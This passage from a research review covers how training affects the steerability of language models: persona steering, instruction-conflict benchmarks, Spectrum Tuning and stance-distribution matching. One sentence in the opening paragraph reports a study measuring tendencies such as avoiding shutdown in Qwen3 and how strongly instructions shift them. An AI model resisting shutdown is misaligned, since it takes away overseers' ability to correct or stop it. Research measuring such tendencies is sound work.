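Such mixed training can make a model easier to steer. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, asked models to write statements that a person with a given background and opinion would agree with. Among versions of Llama 2, 81.1% of statements supported the assigned opinion after supervised fine-tuning, 87.8% after DPO and 90.3% after RLHF. The RLHF models had different training data from the others, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence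 Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3 30B on a test of tendencies such as avoiding shutdown. Adding a short instruction for or against such behaviour changed its rate by 79 percentage points in the instruction-tuned version, but only 35 in the base model.

The persona experiment also tested whether a model's default predicts which way it is easier to steer. Models were easier to steer towards the side they chose in a multiple-choice survey 51.5% of the time, which is close to chance. This is evidence against any simple rule that models are harder to steer against their defaults.

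However, the RLHF models' statements for a given persona were up to 58.2% less varied in meaning, so a user can get the requested side of an argument but only a narrow version of it. Models were also 9.7% less steerable towards unusual combinations than towards common ones. When asked to write as a political liberal who supports more military spending, for example, they sometimes wrote the stereotypical opinion instead.

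The amount of training may help reconcile these results with the one-sided experiments. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied prompts containing information that contradicts what a model has learned. During instruction fine-tuning, the models' reliance on the prompt first rose, as expected, and then fell. Steerability could similarly rise early in training and fall later, although their study concerned facts, not perspectives.

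Models also fail at instructions that go against their habits of format and correctness. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 instructions that conflict with common training habits. One asks for ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs. Another gives the model ten easy questions and tells it to get exactly five right. OpenAI's o3 did best on the English version, at 75.7%. Qwen3-235B-Instruct ranked fifth on the ordinary IFEval but fifteenth on this test, where it scored 40.3%. The Qwen3-235B model that reasons before answering scored 54.2%.

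The reasoning version's higher score suggests that some models can override a habit if they first work out what the instruction requires. But *Inverse IFEval* did not measure how narrow each model's default was or compare the models with their base versions, so it can't show that narrowing caused the failures. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the instructions are artificial.

A model may also follow an instruction at first and then gradually stop. *Persistent Personas?* (2026) tested models in long dialogues and found that they gradually lost their assigned personas, especially when they also had a task to complete. Their replies became more like those they gave with no persona.

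### Learning a perspective from examples

Users often can't put what they want into an instruction. Someone who wants an email in their own style may have to show the model emails they wrote earlier. The model must then set aside its usual style and infer the user's from a few examples. In the Spectrum Tuning paper, Sorensen and colleagues call this in-context steerability too, and they find that ordinary instruction tuning often weakens it.

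They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as predicting one person's survey answers from that person's other answers. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, which is close to what such models are trained on. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which also supplied examples in the prompt, accuracy rose in eight of 24 comparisons and fell in two. The tuned models could still use examples to apply what they had already learned, but they were worse at using them to depart from their default predictions.

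Much of the damage from instruction tuning was overconfidence. When predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, the instruction-tuned Gemma was right 40.4% of the time and the base model 42.1%, but the tuned model's confidence was off by about 22 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 for the base model. The difference would barely affect someone who needs a single best guess, but it would matter more to someone who samples many answers or wants the model to ask when it is unsure.

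Spectrum Tuning is their remedy. The researchers assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, individual preferences, poems in a fixed form and draws from random distributions. They then trained base models as follows:

1. Write a description of the task, followed by many examples of its outputs in random order, each with its input if it has one.
2. Train the model to predict the outputs, but not the description or the inputs.
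3. Leave out the description in a fifth of cases, so that the model has to infer the task from the examples.
4. Go through the data only once.

The model has to predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that could come next. As more examples appear, it can adjust to the particular person or process behind them.

The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real proportions. If 60% of people answer yes to a question and the model gives yes a probability of p, the average loss is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p). This is 0.67 at p = 0.6 and rises to 1.85 at p = 0.99. A model that maximised its share of correct guesses would instead answer yes every time.

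The table shows averages over the three model families. The first two rows come from 22 other tasks whose answers a program can check. The last row measures how far a model's answers are from a target distribution, such as the answers people gave to a survey, where zero is a perfect match.

| | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different valid answers in 100, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
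| Different valid answers in 100, with three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
| Distance from the target distribution | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

The largest gain came when the prompt contained only a description. The new models then gave valid answers more than 60% of the time, and about half of those answers were distinct. On new steering tasks, Spectrum Tuning mostly matched the base model. Its multiple-choice accuracy was about the same in 10 of 15 comparisons, better in three and worse in two.

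Starting from the instruction-tuned models worked almost as well as starting from the base models, with 33.4 and 45.2 different valid answers and the same distance of 0.069. As with recognition tuning, fairly brief further training recovered much of what earlier training had suppressed.

Models trained with Spectrum Tuning performed about as well as base models on standard tests, and worse than instruction-tuned ones. They were good at adopting a person's outlook from examples but much less reliable at obeying explicit constraints, and often ignored precise requirements such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that one model cannot do both well, in which case developers would need separate models or a way of combining them.

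### Setting how often each perspective appears

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent default collapse during preference tuning. In stance-distribution matching, the developer chooses a target distribution q, which states how often replies should express each perspective. Training then maximises the usual RLHF objective J minus a second penalty:

J(π) − κ KL(p ‖ q),

where p is the distribution of perspectives in the model's replies and κ is the weight of the penalty.

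The penalty depends only on the total for each perspective, so changing the mix of replies within a perspective doesn't reduce it. The researchers prove that the optimum keeps exactly the same mix as ordinary RLHF. For example, if two replies about a trip recommend a detailed plan, two recommend an open itinerary, and the developer requires an even split between the perspectives, the two replies within each pair keep the same proportions relative to each other as under ordinary RLHF.

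| Reply | Ordinary optimum | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan, first version | 60% | 33.3% |
| Detailed plan, second version | 30% | 16.7% |
| Open itinerary, first version | 8% | 40% |
| Open itinerary, second version | 2% | 10% |

The first detailed plan is still twice as likely as the second, and the first open itinerary is still four times as likely as the other. The method therefore restores missing perspectives, but if RLHF has reduced a perspective to one stock reply, that reply still dominates that perspective.

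With a finite penalty, the result falls between the ordinary optimum and the target. If p₀ is the distribution of perspectives at the ordinary optimum, the new share of perspective s is

p*(s) ∝ p₀(s)^(β/(β+κ)) · q(s)^(κ/(β+κ)).

Suppose the reference model and the target both split evenly between two perspectives, and replies expressing the first earn a reward 0.1 higher. At β = 0.01, the first perspective gets 99.995% of replies under the ordinary optimum. Adding the new penalty with κ = 0.1 reduces that share to 71%. Lowering β further raises it to at most 73%, so the second perspective does not vanish however weak the ordinary KL penalty becomes. But a fixed κ offers little protection against large reward gaps. If the gap were 1, the first perspective's share would again approach 99.995%.

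One judge model identifies the requests that involve the chosen value, and another scores each reply on a seven-point scale from one end of that value to the other. The method compares the target with the distribution of scores across all relevant requests, because estimating a separate distribution for each request would take many more samples. A model could therefore meet the target by always recommending a detailed plan for one trip and always recommending an open itinerary for another. Someone who repeated the same request might then see only one perspective, even though users as a group would see both.

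The researchers tested this in only two runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each run rewarded one side of one cultural value and set a target distribution for another. In the first run, the probability of the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, while the divergence from the target on the other value fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the rewarded side rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because fewer replies were neutral. The two goals partly conflicted in that run because many of the questions involved both values.

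The method can shift a default while the model is being trained on another reward, at least as measured by the judge model that also supplied the training signal. Its effect on steerability has not been tested, and a model could express perspectives in the right proportions but be unable to adopt one on request.
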